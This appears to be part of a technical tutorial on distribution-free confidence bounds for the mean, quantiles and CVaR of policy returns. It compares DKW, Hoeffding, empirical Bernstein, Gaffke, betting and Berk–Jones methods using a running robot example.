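|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.11 | [10.08, ∞) | 12.90 | [11.82, ∞) |
| 30% quantile | 10 | [9, 11] | 10 | [10, 11] |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 8.90 | [4.56, 10.14] | 8.71 | [7.28, 9.21] |

With 100 simulations, the lower end of the CVaR interval is 4.34 below the estimate and the upper end only 1.24 above it. For the lower end, the calculation replaces rewards of roughly 10 in the tail with rewards of 0. For the upper end, it drops the lowest 13.6% of rewards and fills the tail with the rewards just above the 30% quantile, which are not much higher. With 1,000 simulations, the lower gap shrinks to 1.43, about a third of its previous size, in line with the square-root rule for ε.

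The bounds for a second system, "leader_sync", are simple enough to check by hand. Its estimated CVaR is 1.00, because the lowest 30% of its rewards were all 1. With a half-width of 0.136 and a lowest possible reward of 0, the lower bound is (0.3 − 0.136)/0.3 = 0.55, which is what MODES reports. The upper bound is 1.00, the same as the estimate.

### What survives without a known limit

The mean of "coupon" has no finite upper bound because MODES had no upper limit for the total reward. The lower bound of 10.08 does not depend on the upper limit b, because above the highest observed return F̂ is 1 and the integrand in Anderson's bound is 0.

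In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) prove that the lower bound comes arbitrarily close to the true mean as the number of simulations grows, even though it discards the best returns. This holds for non-negative rewards with a finite mean, even when the rewards have no upper limit.

Each bound needs the following limits.

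| Quantity | Lower bound needs | Upper bound needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | a | b |
| Quantile at t | no limit if t > ε | no limit if t ≤ 1 − ε |
| CVaR at t | a | no limit if t ≤ 1 − ε |
| Entropic risk | a | no limit |

Entropic risk has a finite upper bound without b because very high returns contribute almost nothing to E[exp(−γG)], however high they are.

For someone worried about a policy, the important entries are those that need a, the lowest possible return. If a were −100 instead of 0 in the running example, with the same 100 observed returns, the lower bound on the mean would drop from 0.720 to −11.5, and the lower bound on CVaR for the worst 30% would drop from 0.300 to −40.5. The bound on the 20% quantile would still be 0.2. MODES could not work out a lower limit on the reward for a third system, "embedded", so it gave no interval for the mean or CVaR. Its interval for the 30%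 quantile still narrowed from [0.10, 0.20] at 100 simulations to [0.15, 0.19] at 1,000.

Vincent and colleagues suggest that users whose costs have no natural limit can clip them to a chosen range. For returns, this means counting everything below some floor as equal to the floor. The guarantee then holds for the clipped returns, whose mean can be far above the true mean if the policy has rare disasters. Clipping high returns keeps a lower bound on the mean valid, since it can only reduce the mean. The alternative to clipping is to make an assumption about the tail. For example, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers unbounded variables with light tails, such as sub-Gaussian ones, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution.

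### Quantile intervals that never shrink

With more episodes, the bounds on the mean and CVaR converge to the true value, provided the returns have a known range. Quantile intervals may not converge, as a simple example from Budde and colleagues shows. A random variable is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its median is 1. The upper bound on the median would be 1 only if the lower edge of the band reached 0.5 at the value 1. But F is exactly 0.5 there, and the lower edge of a valid band practically always lies below F, so the upper bound is 2 however many samples there are.

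A different inequality would not help. If the value 1 had a probability of 49.9% instead of 50%, the median would be 2, and for any number of samples, some probability below 50% is too close to 50% to be distinguished from it. Likewise, in the running example, if exactly 10% of the policy's episodes return 0.2, the two-sided interval for the 10% quantile remains [0.2, 0.9] even after a million episodes.

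Only the upper end of the interval has this problem. As ε shrinks, the sample quantile at t − ε approaches Q(t) from below, so a tester who wants a guaranteed minimum is unaffected. Away from such borderline shares, discrete returns can even help. After 100 simulations, the interval for the 30% quantile of "leader_sync" is [1, 1], whereas no finite sample could give a zero-width interval for a continuous distribution.

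### The CVaR inequalities of Brown and of Thomas and Learned-Miller

Brown (2007) showed in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* that, for bounded random variables, the probability of a given error in the usual CVaR estimate falls exponentially with the sample size. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) improved on this result in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, using the DKW inequality. Their bounds are weighted sums of the sorted sample, and Vincent and colleagues note that the cost version of the simpler formula above is equivalent.

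Both papers treat high values as bad, so their upper bounds on the CVaR of a cost correspond to lower bounds on the CVaR of a return. Thomas and Learned-Miller prove that their optimistic bound, which limits how good the tail can be, is always tighter than Brown's. Neither paper's pessimistic bound, which matters more for safety, is always tighter than the other's.

Here the band-based bound needs fewer assumptions. Brown's pessimistic bound requires a continuous distribution with limits at both ends, so it does not apply to the two-valued returns of the running example. The bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller allows jumps and needs a limit only on the bad side. In their published comparison, they wrongly stated that the bound on costs did not depend on the highest possible cost. Thomas (2020) corrected this to the lowest possible cost in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at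 Risk Errata*. For returns, the lower bound on CVaR depends on a and not on b.

Brown's bound is tighter for very small tails because its margin grows in proportion to 1/√t as t shrinks, while the band-based margin grows in proportion to 1/t. Going from the worst 20% of episodes to the worst 5% doubles Brown's margin but quadruples the factor ε/t. Brown's margin grows more slowly because the observed share of episodes in a small tail typically misses the true share t by about √(t/n), and dividing by t to average over the tail gives 1/√(tn). The half-width ε of the DKW band does not shrink with t.

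This weakness mattered less in practice than one would expect from the formulas. In their experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their pessimistic bound significantly tighter than Brown's in most cases. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) calls their inequalities very sharp empirically, despite the suboptimal dependence on t.

Later work extended the band argument to samples from a substitute distribution. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives the inequalities of Thomas and Learned-Miller as a special case of bounds that compare two random variables. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies such bounds to policies that act on incomplete observations. If the distribution functions of the real and the substitute returns differ by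 at most η at every threshold, the tester can replace ε with ε + η in the upper edge of the band. If the 100 episodes of the running example had come from a simplified simulator with η = 0.05, the lower bound on CVaR for the worst 30% would fall from 0.300 to 0.150.

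## Choosing a bound when only the mean or the success rate matters

A tester who wants only the mean return can bound it directly, without a band around the whole distribution. Several inequalities do this, and their bounds differ because they use different amounts of information from the sample. For the 100 episodes of the running example, whose average return is 0.83, the lower bound on the mean ranges from 0.686 to 0.782 depending on the method.

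### Four standard bounds

In the table, Ḡ is the average return, V is the sample variance (with n − 1 in the denominator) and ε is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). All four bounds require independent episodes.

| Bound | Lower confidence bound | Further assumptions | Uses from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Ḡ − (b − a)·ε | returns in [a, b] | average |
| Empirical Bernstein | Ḡ − √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7(b − a)·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) | returns in [a, b] | average and sample variance |
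| DKW | average after replacing the best share ε of returns with a | returns of at least a, identically distributed | sorted returns |
| Clopper–Pearson | success rate at which k or more successes in n episodes have probability δ | only success or failure, constant success rate | number of successes k |

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, subtracts the same margin from the sample mean however much the returns vary. The margin has to be large enough for a policy that returns a or b with equal probability, which has the largest variance possible in the range. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of Hoeffding intervals, which stay very wide even when the variance is very low.

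Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the worst-case variance with one estimated from the sample. They started from Bennett's inequality, whose margin for returns between 0 and 1 is

√(2σ²·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n),

where σ² is the true variance. Since σ is unknown, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ it is no larger than √V + √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). Spending half of δ on each statement and inserting the second into the first gives the formula in the table. The division of δ turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). Of the factor 7/3 in the last term, 1/3 comes from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about σ.

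The last term is outside the square root, so it shrinks as 1/n. Putting it inside by mistake would make it shrink only as 1/√n and lower the bound for the 100-episode sample from 0.686 to 0.530. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) mentions a later refinement that allows n in place of n − 1 in this term when there are at least five episodes, which raises the bound here by less than 0.001.

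The Clopper–Pearson bound applies when each episode either succeeds or fails. Its 95% lower bound is the true success rate at which the observed number of successes, or more, would have a 5% probability. With 90 successes in 100 episodes, the bound is 0.836. Hoeffding and DKW both give 0.778 for the same data, and empirical Bernstein gives 0.731. Clopper–Pearson is tighter because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an inequality that must hold for every distribution on the range.

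For a two-sided 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 0.01, Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 simulated episodes, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. They recommend never using Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities.

Clopper–Pearson can also give a lower bound on the mean. Suppose the tester decided before the test to count a return of at least 0.9 as a success. Then at least 83.6% of episodes return 0.9 or more and the rest return at least 0, so the mean is at least 0.836 × 0.9 = 0.753. This is higher than the DKW bound of 0.720, but it depends on a lucky choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.91, the same 100 episodes would have given a bound of 0.

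### Why the ranking changes with the number of episodes

These are the one-sided 95% confidence bounds on the mean for the running example and for a sample ten times larger with the same proportions.

| Bound | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.708 | 0.791 |
| DKW | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.686 | 0.803 |

Empirical Bernstein is the loosest of the three bounds at 100 episodes and the tightest at 1,000. Its margin is the sum of a variance term, which falls from 0.057 to 0.018, and a range term, which falls from 0.087 to 0.009. The range term shrinks by a factor of ten, while the margins of the other two bounds shrink by a factor of about three.

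A small sample gives only a loose bound on the standard deviation. The 100-episode sample has a standard deviation of 0.211, but Maurer and Pontil's method puts an upper bound of 0.484 on the true value. Returns between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the tester has learned almost nothing from the sample variance. With 1,000 episodes the upper bound falls to 0.296, and the low variance of the policy's returns starts to tighten the bound on their mean.

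With these proportions, empirical Bernstein becomes tighter than Hoeffding at about 175 episodes and tighter than DKW at about 265. Both thresholds are higher for a policy with more variable returns, and if the standard deviation is above about 45% of the range, empirical Bernstein never becomes tighter than Hoeffding at 95% confidence. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) likewise found, in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, that in practice the DKW-based bound is significantly tighter than empirical Bernstein unless the sample is large and the variance is tiny compared with the range.

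Safety certificates often meet those conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the empirical Bernstein bound because it gives tighter guarantees when the variance is small.

### What DKW gains over Hoeffding

Both lower bounds use the same ε. Hoeffding's inequality always subtracts ε times the full range, which is 0.122 in the running example. The DKW bound subtracts only 0.110, because the best returns are 0.9 rather than 1.

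The difference grows when the upper limit b is loose. If the rules of the task allowed returns up to 10 but the policy never exceeded 0.9 in the test, Hoeffding's bound would be −0.39 and the empirical Bernstein bound would be −0.10. Both are vacuous because they are below the lowest possible return. The DKW bound would still be 0.720.

Budde and colleagues prove that, for the same confidence level and the same sample of returns in [a, b], the two-sided DKW interval lies inside the two-sided Hoeffding interval and is at least half as wide. The two intervals coincide when the best fraction ε of the returns all equal b and the worst fraction ε all equal a.

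When all returns are equal, the interval is half as wide as Hoeffding's. Let x be the common return. Moving a share ε from x down to a lowers the mean by ε(x − a), and moving the same share from x up to b raises it by ε(b − x), so the interval's width is ε(b − a). Hoeffding's interval extends by ε(b − a) in each direction, which gives a width of 2ε(b − a).

Budde and colleagues came close to this limit in experiments on 44 benchmark problems, where they computed both intervals from 500,000 simulations per problem. Hoeffding's half-width was on average (geometric mean) 1.72 times that of DKW. Because their upper limits on the reward were loose, most of DKW's gain was at the lower end of the interval, which lay close to the true value, while the upper end was similar to Hoeffding's. The factor of 1.72 therefore understates the benefit for a tester who wants only a guaranteed minimum.

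DKW has no advantage over Hoeffding when the tester first fixes the interval's width and then works out how many episodes are needed. The tester has to allow for the worst sample, and for that sample the two intervals are the same. Budde and colleagues recommend Hoeffding for this case and DKW when the number of episodes is fixed.

### Tighter bounds for small samples

In the same experiments, with 1,000 simulations per interval and 5,000 repetitions, the nominal 95% DKW intervals were correct at least 99.9% of the time on every problem. Coverage that high suggests that a valid bound could be tighter.

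Phan and colleagues found one that is never looser than Anderson's band-based bound, for any sample at all. The band fixes one curve that has to lie above F at every threshold. Their method works with many random curves instead. In the version for a lower bound, the tester

1. chooses a rule that ranks whole samples from bad to good, such as Anderson's bound itself,
2. draws n uniform random numbers to stand for the unknown heights of the n returns on F,
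3. finds the lowest mean that these heights allow for any sample ranked at least as high as the observed one,
4. repeats the last two steps, say 10,000 times, and takes the 5% quantile of the results.

Computing the bound for 50 episodes takes a few seconds. When every return is 0 or 1 and the ranking uses the sample average, the result is exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Phan and colleagues' bound can use the upper limit b, which Anderson's lower bound ignores. They simulated upper bounds for three distributions and found the largest gains over Anderson's for the one with a long tail of high values, and almost no gain when most values were high. For a lower bound, the equivalent of the best case is a long tail of low values, which is typical of a trained policy with mostly good returns and a tail of bad ones. They proved coverage for every sample size, whereas a popular approximate method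 they tested failed on small samples.

An older, simpler method, which Norbert Gaffke suggested in 2005, adds one imaginary episode with the lowest possible return to the sample. The tester draws n + 1 exponentially distributed numbers, divides each by their total, and uses the results as weights to average the n + 1 returns. The tester repeats this many times and takes the 5% quantile of the averages as the lower bound. In the running example, the bound is 0.782 at 100 episodes and 0.818 at 1,000, far above all three standard bounds.

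Gaffke only conjectured that this bound was valid, and Phan and colleagues still listed it as unproven in 2021, so for years nobody could use it as a guarantee. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved the conjecture for independent data. Ming and colleagues show that the interval's width approaches that of the usual normal interval as n grows. In their simulations, Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those compared in every setting, often by a wide margin when the variance was small. They also prove that the underlying test can be improved slightly, although this does not yet lead to a generally shorter interval.

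### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turned the question into a game. Suppose someone claims that the mean return is at most 0.75. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each episode, that the return will be higher. After a return G, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(G − 0.75),

where λ is the stake. If the claim is true, no way of betting makes the wealth grow on average, so its expected final value is at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. A final wealth of 20 or more therefore refutes the claim with 95% confidence.

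With λ = 1 and a claimed mean of 0.75, each of the 90 good episodes in the running example multiplies the tester's wealth by 1.15, and each of the ten bad ones multiplies it by 0.45. The final wealth is about 99, which is above the threshold of 20, so the tester can reject a mean of 0.75. Repeating the calculation for other claimed means shows that the final wealth drops below 20 at 0.766, which is the lower confidence bound.

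The stake must be chosen before each return is known, and for a claimed mean m it must not exceed 1/m, so that a return of 0 cannot make the wealth negative. Any rule that meets these conditions gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others. A stake of 0.5 would have lowered the bound from 0.766 to 0.756. With 1,000 episodes, a stake of 1 is too risky and gives only 0.792, while 0.37 gives 0.812. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas make the stake proportional to 1/√(nv), where v is a variance estimated from earlier episodes. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) distinguishes this betting method from the version of empirical Bernstein that is also in their paper. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) improves on that version for large samples and stays valid at every sample size.

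Recent work on betting has concentrated on how to set the stakes. Vorácek and Orabona's STaR-Bets recalculates the stake after every episode from the wealth still needed to reach the target and the number of episodes left. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* why its bound is still wider than necessary. STaR-Bets stops betting once the wealth reaches the target, so batches that start well but end up mediocre use up part of the permitted 5% error probability. By contrast, the most powerful test for normally distributed data uses only the final total.

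Their own method imitates that test. At every episode, it chooses the stake that keeps the ratio of wealth to target close to the probability, given the results so far, that the ideal test will reject the claim at the end. The method assumes normality only to choose the stakes, so the bound is valid for any returns in the range. For independent, identically distributed returns, its width approaches that of the normal interval. In their simulations, it gave tighter bounds than STaR-Bets for every distribution once n was large enough, and was about as tight as Gaffke's interval. A version that also randomises the final threshold gave tighter bounds than both, but two testers with the same data could then report different bounds.

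Betting bounds allow episodes to be dependent, as long as the expected return of each episode is μ whatever happened before. They would be valid for an office with calm and chaotic weeks if the mean return stayed the same throughout. The guarantee does not apply if the can-collecting robot starts a shift with charge left over from the previous one, because a bad shift then lowers the expected return of the next.

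### Why approximate intervals look tighter

The textbook lower bound on a mean is Ḡ − 1.645·√(V/n), where 1.645 is the 95% quantile of the standard normal distribution. For the running example it gives 0.795, higher than every guaranteed bound so far. The bootstrap, another popular method, draws many new samples of size n from the observed returns, with replacement, and takes a low quantile of their averages. Both methods estimate the spread of the average from the sample alone, so they don't account for returns missing from it.

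Suppose a policy returns 0.9 in 99% of episodes and crashes in the other 1%, with a return of −100. Its mean return is −0.109. A test of 100 episodes contains no crash with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. All the returns are then 0.9 and their variance is 0, so the normal formula gives a lower bound of 0.9 on the mean. The bootstrap gives the same bound, because every resample contains only returns of 0.9. With either method, a bound with a nominal failure rate of 5% is therefore wrong in at least 37% of tests. If crashes happen once in 1,000 episodes, it is wrong in about 90% of tests.

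Budde and colleagues measured a failure of this kind. In a small system whose mean depended on a rare, very large reward, the normal interval from 500 simulations covered the true mean only 39% of the time, at a nominal 95%. On their 44 benchmark problems, with 1,000 simulations each, the damage was milder:

| Interval, nominal 95% | Problems with coverage below 95% | Lowest coverage | Average coverage |
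|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| Student's t | 32 | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| Normal, sampling until narrow enough | 24 | 72.3% | 93.7% |
| Hoeffding | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| DKW | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |

Many of the shortfalls in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but about ten in each row are statistically significant. The approximate intervals are nearly right on most problems, but a tester with a new policy cannot tell from the sample whether the policy is one of the exceptions.

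A common rule of thumb is that Student's t can be trusted with more than 30 observations. Phan and colleagues found that it fails with fewer than 30 even for uniformly distributed values, and they warn that averages of importance-weighted returns can remain skewed with far more than 30.

### When no episode fails

A test without a single failure is a common result for a well-trained policy, and here the normal formula is useless: it puts the success rate at 100% with no margin. The exact bound takes one line to derive. If each episode fails with probability p, then n episodes in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out every p for which this is less than δ. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

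p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after n episodes without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 100 episodes the exact limit is 2.95%.

Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of episodes fail takes 299 episodes without a failure, whereas the one-sided DKW band needs 14,979. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 episodes without a failure. To allow for one failure and still claim 1%, the tester has to plan for 473 episodes from the start, because extending a 299-episode test after its first failure would not give 95% confidence.

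Because unseen crashes can lower the mean, the rule also limits how high a valid lower bound on the mean can be. For the crashing policy and a test with 100 returns of 0.9, the limit is 0.9 − 0.0295 × 100.9 = −2.08. Gaffke's bound equals this limit. Empirical Bernstein gives −7.9 and DKW gives −11.4, so most of the gap between these two bounds and the sample mean of 0.9 is avoidable.

### The gap between the average and the certified mean

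In the running example, the average is 0.83 and the DKW bound is 0.720, a gap of 0.110. Roughly 0.035 of this gap is ordinary sampling error, as estimated by the normal formula. Gaffke's bound is 0.013 lower than the normal formula's, but it has a guarantee that the normal formula lacks. The remaining 0.062 arises because the DKW inequality is cruder than Gaffke's.

If the proportions in the running example stayed the same, certifying a mean of 0.80 with 95% confidence would take about the following number of episodes.

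| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,660 |
| DKW | 1,350 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 840 |
| Gaffke | 210 |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | 130 |

At one shift a day, the can-collecting robot would need seven months with Gaffke's bound and more than four years with Hoeffding's.

As with the two sides of the band, the tester has to choose the method before the test or divide δ among all the bounds computed.

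| Outcome | Sample size | Bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | any | Clopper–Pearson; 1 − δ^(1/n) on the failure rate if nothing failed | exact binomial calculation |
| Return in a known range, independent episodes | any | Gaffke | closest to the average in the examples, proven valid |
| The same, with a simple formula | up to a few hundred | DKW | never looser than Hoeffding, unaffected by a loose b |
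| The same, with low variance | about a thousand or more | empirical Bernstein | range term has become small |
| Return in a known range, dependent episodes with a constant expected return | any | betting | does not need independence |
| Return in a known range, width fixed before the test | to be calculated | Hoeffding | margin known without data |

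## Why the band is loose at single points and how to tighten it

A tester often cares most about one threshold, such as the return below which a run counts as a crash. At that threshold, the DKW band gives a looser bound than an exact binomial calculation, especially if the event is rare. Most of this looseness comes from the band's constant width. Other bands also hold at every threshold but are narrower where F is close to 0 or 1.

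### What the constant width ignores

At a single threshold, the two-sided DKW half-width equals Hoeffding's for a yes-or-no outcome, so compared with Hoeffding, holding at all thresholds costs nothing.

Both are wider than necessary in the tails because they allow for the same error everywhere. The standard deviation of F̂(x) is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), which is largest where F is 1/2 and shrinks towards 0 at both ends. For large n, the normal approximation gives a 95% half-width of 1.96 standard deviations at a single threshold. At the median that is 0.98/√n, against 1.36/√n for DKW, which is wider because it covers all thresholds at once. The difference is smallest at the median. Estimating F to within 0.05 there takes 738 episodes with DKW and about 385 for a tester who fixed that threshold beforehand.

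Where F is 1%, the interval at a single threshold has a half-width of 0.195/√n. The DKW band is seven times as wide and would need almost 50 times as many episodes to be as narrow.

The band's limits in the tails hardly ever fail. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) bounds the probability of failure at a single point. For continuously distributed returns, the bound implies that the upper curve of a 95% band is too low at the 10% quantile in at most about one batch in 28,000, whereas a tester interested only in that point could have accepted failure in one batch in 40.

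Replacing the DKW formula with exact values narrows the band but does not solve this problem, because the band still has the same width everywhere. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact formula of Birnbaum and Tingey for robot policies. At 95% confidence, the one-sided half-width falls from 0.387 to 0.369 for 10 episodes and from 0.194 to 0.189 for 40. The reduction is useful when each episode takes a person's time.

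### Two bad episodes in 200

Suppose 2 of 200 episodes return no more than one threshold, and 100 return no more than a higher one. The table shows 95% upper limits on the true share of episodes at or below each threshold. In the second row, the tester fixes 20 thresholds in advance and gives each limit a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so that all 20 limits hold together with 95% confidence.

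| Method | 2 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one threshold | 3.1% | 56.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, δ split over 20 thresholds | 5.0% | 60.1% |
| DKW, all thresholds | 9.7% | 58.7% |

In the tail, splitting δ over 20 thresholds gives a limit about half as large as DKW's. At the median, the split limit is worse than DKW's because adding up failure probabilities ignores the correlation between errors at neighbouring thresholds. With these 200 episodes, DKW gives the better limit at the median once the tester splits δ over more than about six thresholds, but at the lower threshold it would do so only after a split over about 130,000.

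The 20 limits also form a complete band, because F never decreases. Between two chosen thresholds, F can be no higher than the limit at the next threshold up. This gives a staircase, which is coarse if the thresholds are far apart, so the tester should place them close together where the answer matters. Each threshold needs only one binomial calculation, so the computing time is negligible.

The tester can also divide δ unequally, for example by giving the lowest thresholds a larger share. If the limit at one threshold then exceeds the limit at a higher threshold, the lower limit applies to both. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) makes the same correction to its own bands and notes that it can only tighten them, without increasing the error probability.

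### The smallest of 299 returns

The two approaches differ even more for quantiles. Suppose a tester wants a lower bound on the 1% quantile, Q(0.01), that is higher than the lowest possible return. The simplest candidate is the smallest observed return. It is too high only if all n returns are above Q(0.01), which has probability at most 0.99ⁿ. As in a test without failures, 299 episodes bring this below 5%.

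The DKW bound on the same quantile is vacuous until ε falls below 0.01, which takes 14,979 episodes. The bound is then the smallest of 14,979 returns rather than the smallest of 299. With the same 14,979 episodes, a tester who counts ranks could instead report roughly the 130th smallest return.

The general rule uses the k-th smallest return, G₍ₖ₎, as a lower bound on Q(t). G₍ₖ₎ exceeds Q(t) only if fewer than k returns are at or below Q(t). Each return is at or below Q(t) with probability at least t, so the tester picks the largest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability t is less than k with probability at most δ. The bound holds even if F has jumps and the range of returns is unknown.

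For the 20% quantile in the running example, k is 14. Only ten of the 100 returns are 0.2, so the 14th smallest is 0.9 and the bound equals the estimate. The DKW bound was only 0.2. For the 5% quantile, k is 2 and the bound is 0.2, where DKW gave a vacuous 0. Each of these bounds has 95% confidence by itself. To have 95% confidence in both at once, the tester has to divide δ between them.

### The same error at every rank

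Ranks also give a band for the whole distribution. If F is continuous, the heights F(G) of the returns are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the i-th smallest of the n heights has a beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i. The tester chooses a small probability η and computes, for each rank, an interval that contains the height with probability 1 − η. Between two observed returns, the band takes its upper limit from the interval for the higher return and its lower limit from the interval for the lower one.

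The value of η must be small enough that all n intervals hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. Dividing δ by n would guarantee this but make the intervals wider than necessary. In *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021) instead search for the η that makes this probability exactly 1 − δ. This η depends only on n and δ. Their large-sample approximation gives an η of about 0.0007 for 10,000 observations at 95%, which is equivalent to dividing δ by roughly 75 instead of 10,000.

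With 10,000 returns, the band's half-width at the median is about 1.7/√n, a quarter wider than the DKW band's. Dividing δ by 10,000 would have made it about 2.3/√n. Below the smallest observed return, the band's upper limit on the CDF is 0.08%, compared with 1.36% for the two-sided DKW band.

Finding η used to be slow. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) credits these bands, which are violated equally often at all points, to Learned-Miller and DeStefano. It simulates a test statistic directly instead of constructing the bands thousands of times. According to Weine and colleagues, simulation takes several minutes for samples in the tens of thousands. Their software looks up η in a precomputed table for the 95% and 99% levels, so the calculation is almost instant.

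### Berk–Jones bands

The derivation of the exponent in the DKW inequality replaced Chernoff's exact exponent h with the simpler 2ε², which is accurate only near the middle of the distribution. A Berk–Jones band keeps the exact exponent. For an observed share s and a possible true share u, it is

K(s, u) = s·ln(s/u) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − u)).

The band consists of all functions F for which K(F̂(x), F(x)) ≤ γ at every threshold x. For a given γ, F(x) must be closer to F̂(x) when the two are near 0 or 1, because K grows faster there. Berk and Jones introduced the underlying test in 1979, and Owen turned it into a band in 1995.

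The constant γ depends only on n and δ. A tester can estimate it by simulating batches of uniform random numbers or compute it exactly with a recursion. According to *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences*, the recursion has worked for samples of up to 3,000. For one-sided bands of any shape, *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (2020) gives an algorithm that computes the exact coverage in time that grows with n². Once γ is known, the tester solves one equation for each value of F̂.

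Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, calculated γ = 0.0113 for 500 observations at 95% confidence. At this sample size, the exact constant-width band has a half-width of 0.0604, close to DKW's 0.0607. They also proposed a refined band, in which γ is larger in the tails and smaller in the middle. Their constants give the following upper limits on F. The last column is for a single threshold chosen beforehand.

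| Observed share F̂ | Constant width | Berk–Jones | Refined band | One threshold, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 57.5% | 56.6% | 54.5% |

The Berk–Jones upper limit is wider than the constant-width one when the observed share is between about 16% and 76%. The difference is modest even at the median, where it is largest (a half-width of 0.075 instead of 0.060), but the ratio grows slowly with n. The refined band removes this growth. In theory it also matches Berk–Jones in the tails, but Dümbgen and Wellner acknowledge that this takes "huge sample sizes". In their experiments with up to 10,000 observations, its margin at the lowest ranks was 1.5 to 2 times that of Berk–Jones.

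These differences carry over to the figures a tester derives from the band. Suppose the running example had 500 episodes in the same proportions, 50 with a return of 0.2 and 450 with 0.9. With two-sided bands, the lower bounds would be:

| Quantity | Estimate | Constant width | Berk–Jones | Refined band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.776 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.178 | 0.157 |

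Replacing the constant-width band with the Berk–Jones band improves the bound on the mean only slightly, but more than doubles the bound on the worst 10% of episodes. The constant-width band allows for 6% of episodes returning 0, although none of the 500 did, and these hypothetical zeros make up most of the worst 10%. The Berk–Jones band allows for only 1.1%.

No band can do much better than this at the lowest returns. Dümbgen and Wellner adapt Bahadur and Savage's argument to show that the upper curve of a valid band rarely starts very close to 0. With 500 episodes and 95% confidence, the curve starts below 0.2% in at most about 14% of tests.

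*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) shows the same pattern. The paper's method certifies the performance that a system reaches except with a chosen failure probability. Berk–Jones gave stronger guarantees than DKW for most failure probabilities, especially small ones, but DKW was sometimes slightly better at intermediate ones. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) uses DKW as the simple baseline and the refined band as the more complex, optimal alternative.

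Berk–Jones and refined bands have exact coverage only for continuous F. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla prove that the refined band's constant remains valid, though conservative, when returns can repeat, as in the running example.

### Weighting by the standard deviation

A more obvious remedy is to make the half-width proportional to the standard deviation of F̂, so that

|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ c·√(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n)

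at every threshold. At one threshold and 95% confidence, c is about 1.96. Unfortunately, a band that covers all thresholds needs a c of more than 6, because of what can happen at the extreme returns.

Suppose the smallest of n returns is so low that F is only s/n there. For small s, a return this low or lower occurs in about a fraction s of batches. F̂ jumps to 1/n at this return, so the gap between F̂ and F is (1 − s)/n, while the standard deviation of F̂ is about √s/n. The gap is therefore about (1 − s)/√s standard deviations, which is 6.2 for s = 0.025. The highest return can produce a gap of just as many standard deviations at the other end, so these two events alone account for the permitted 5%.

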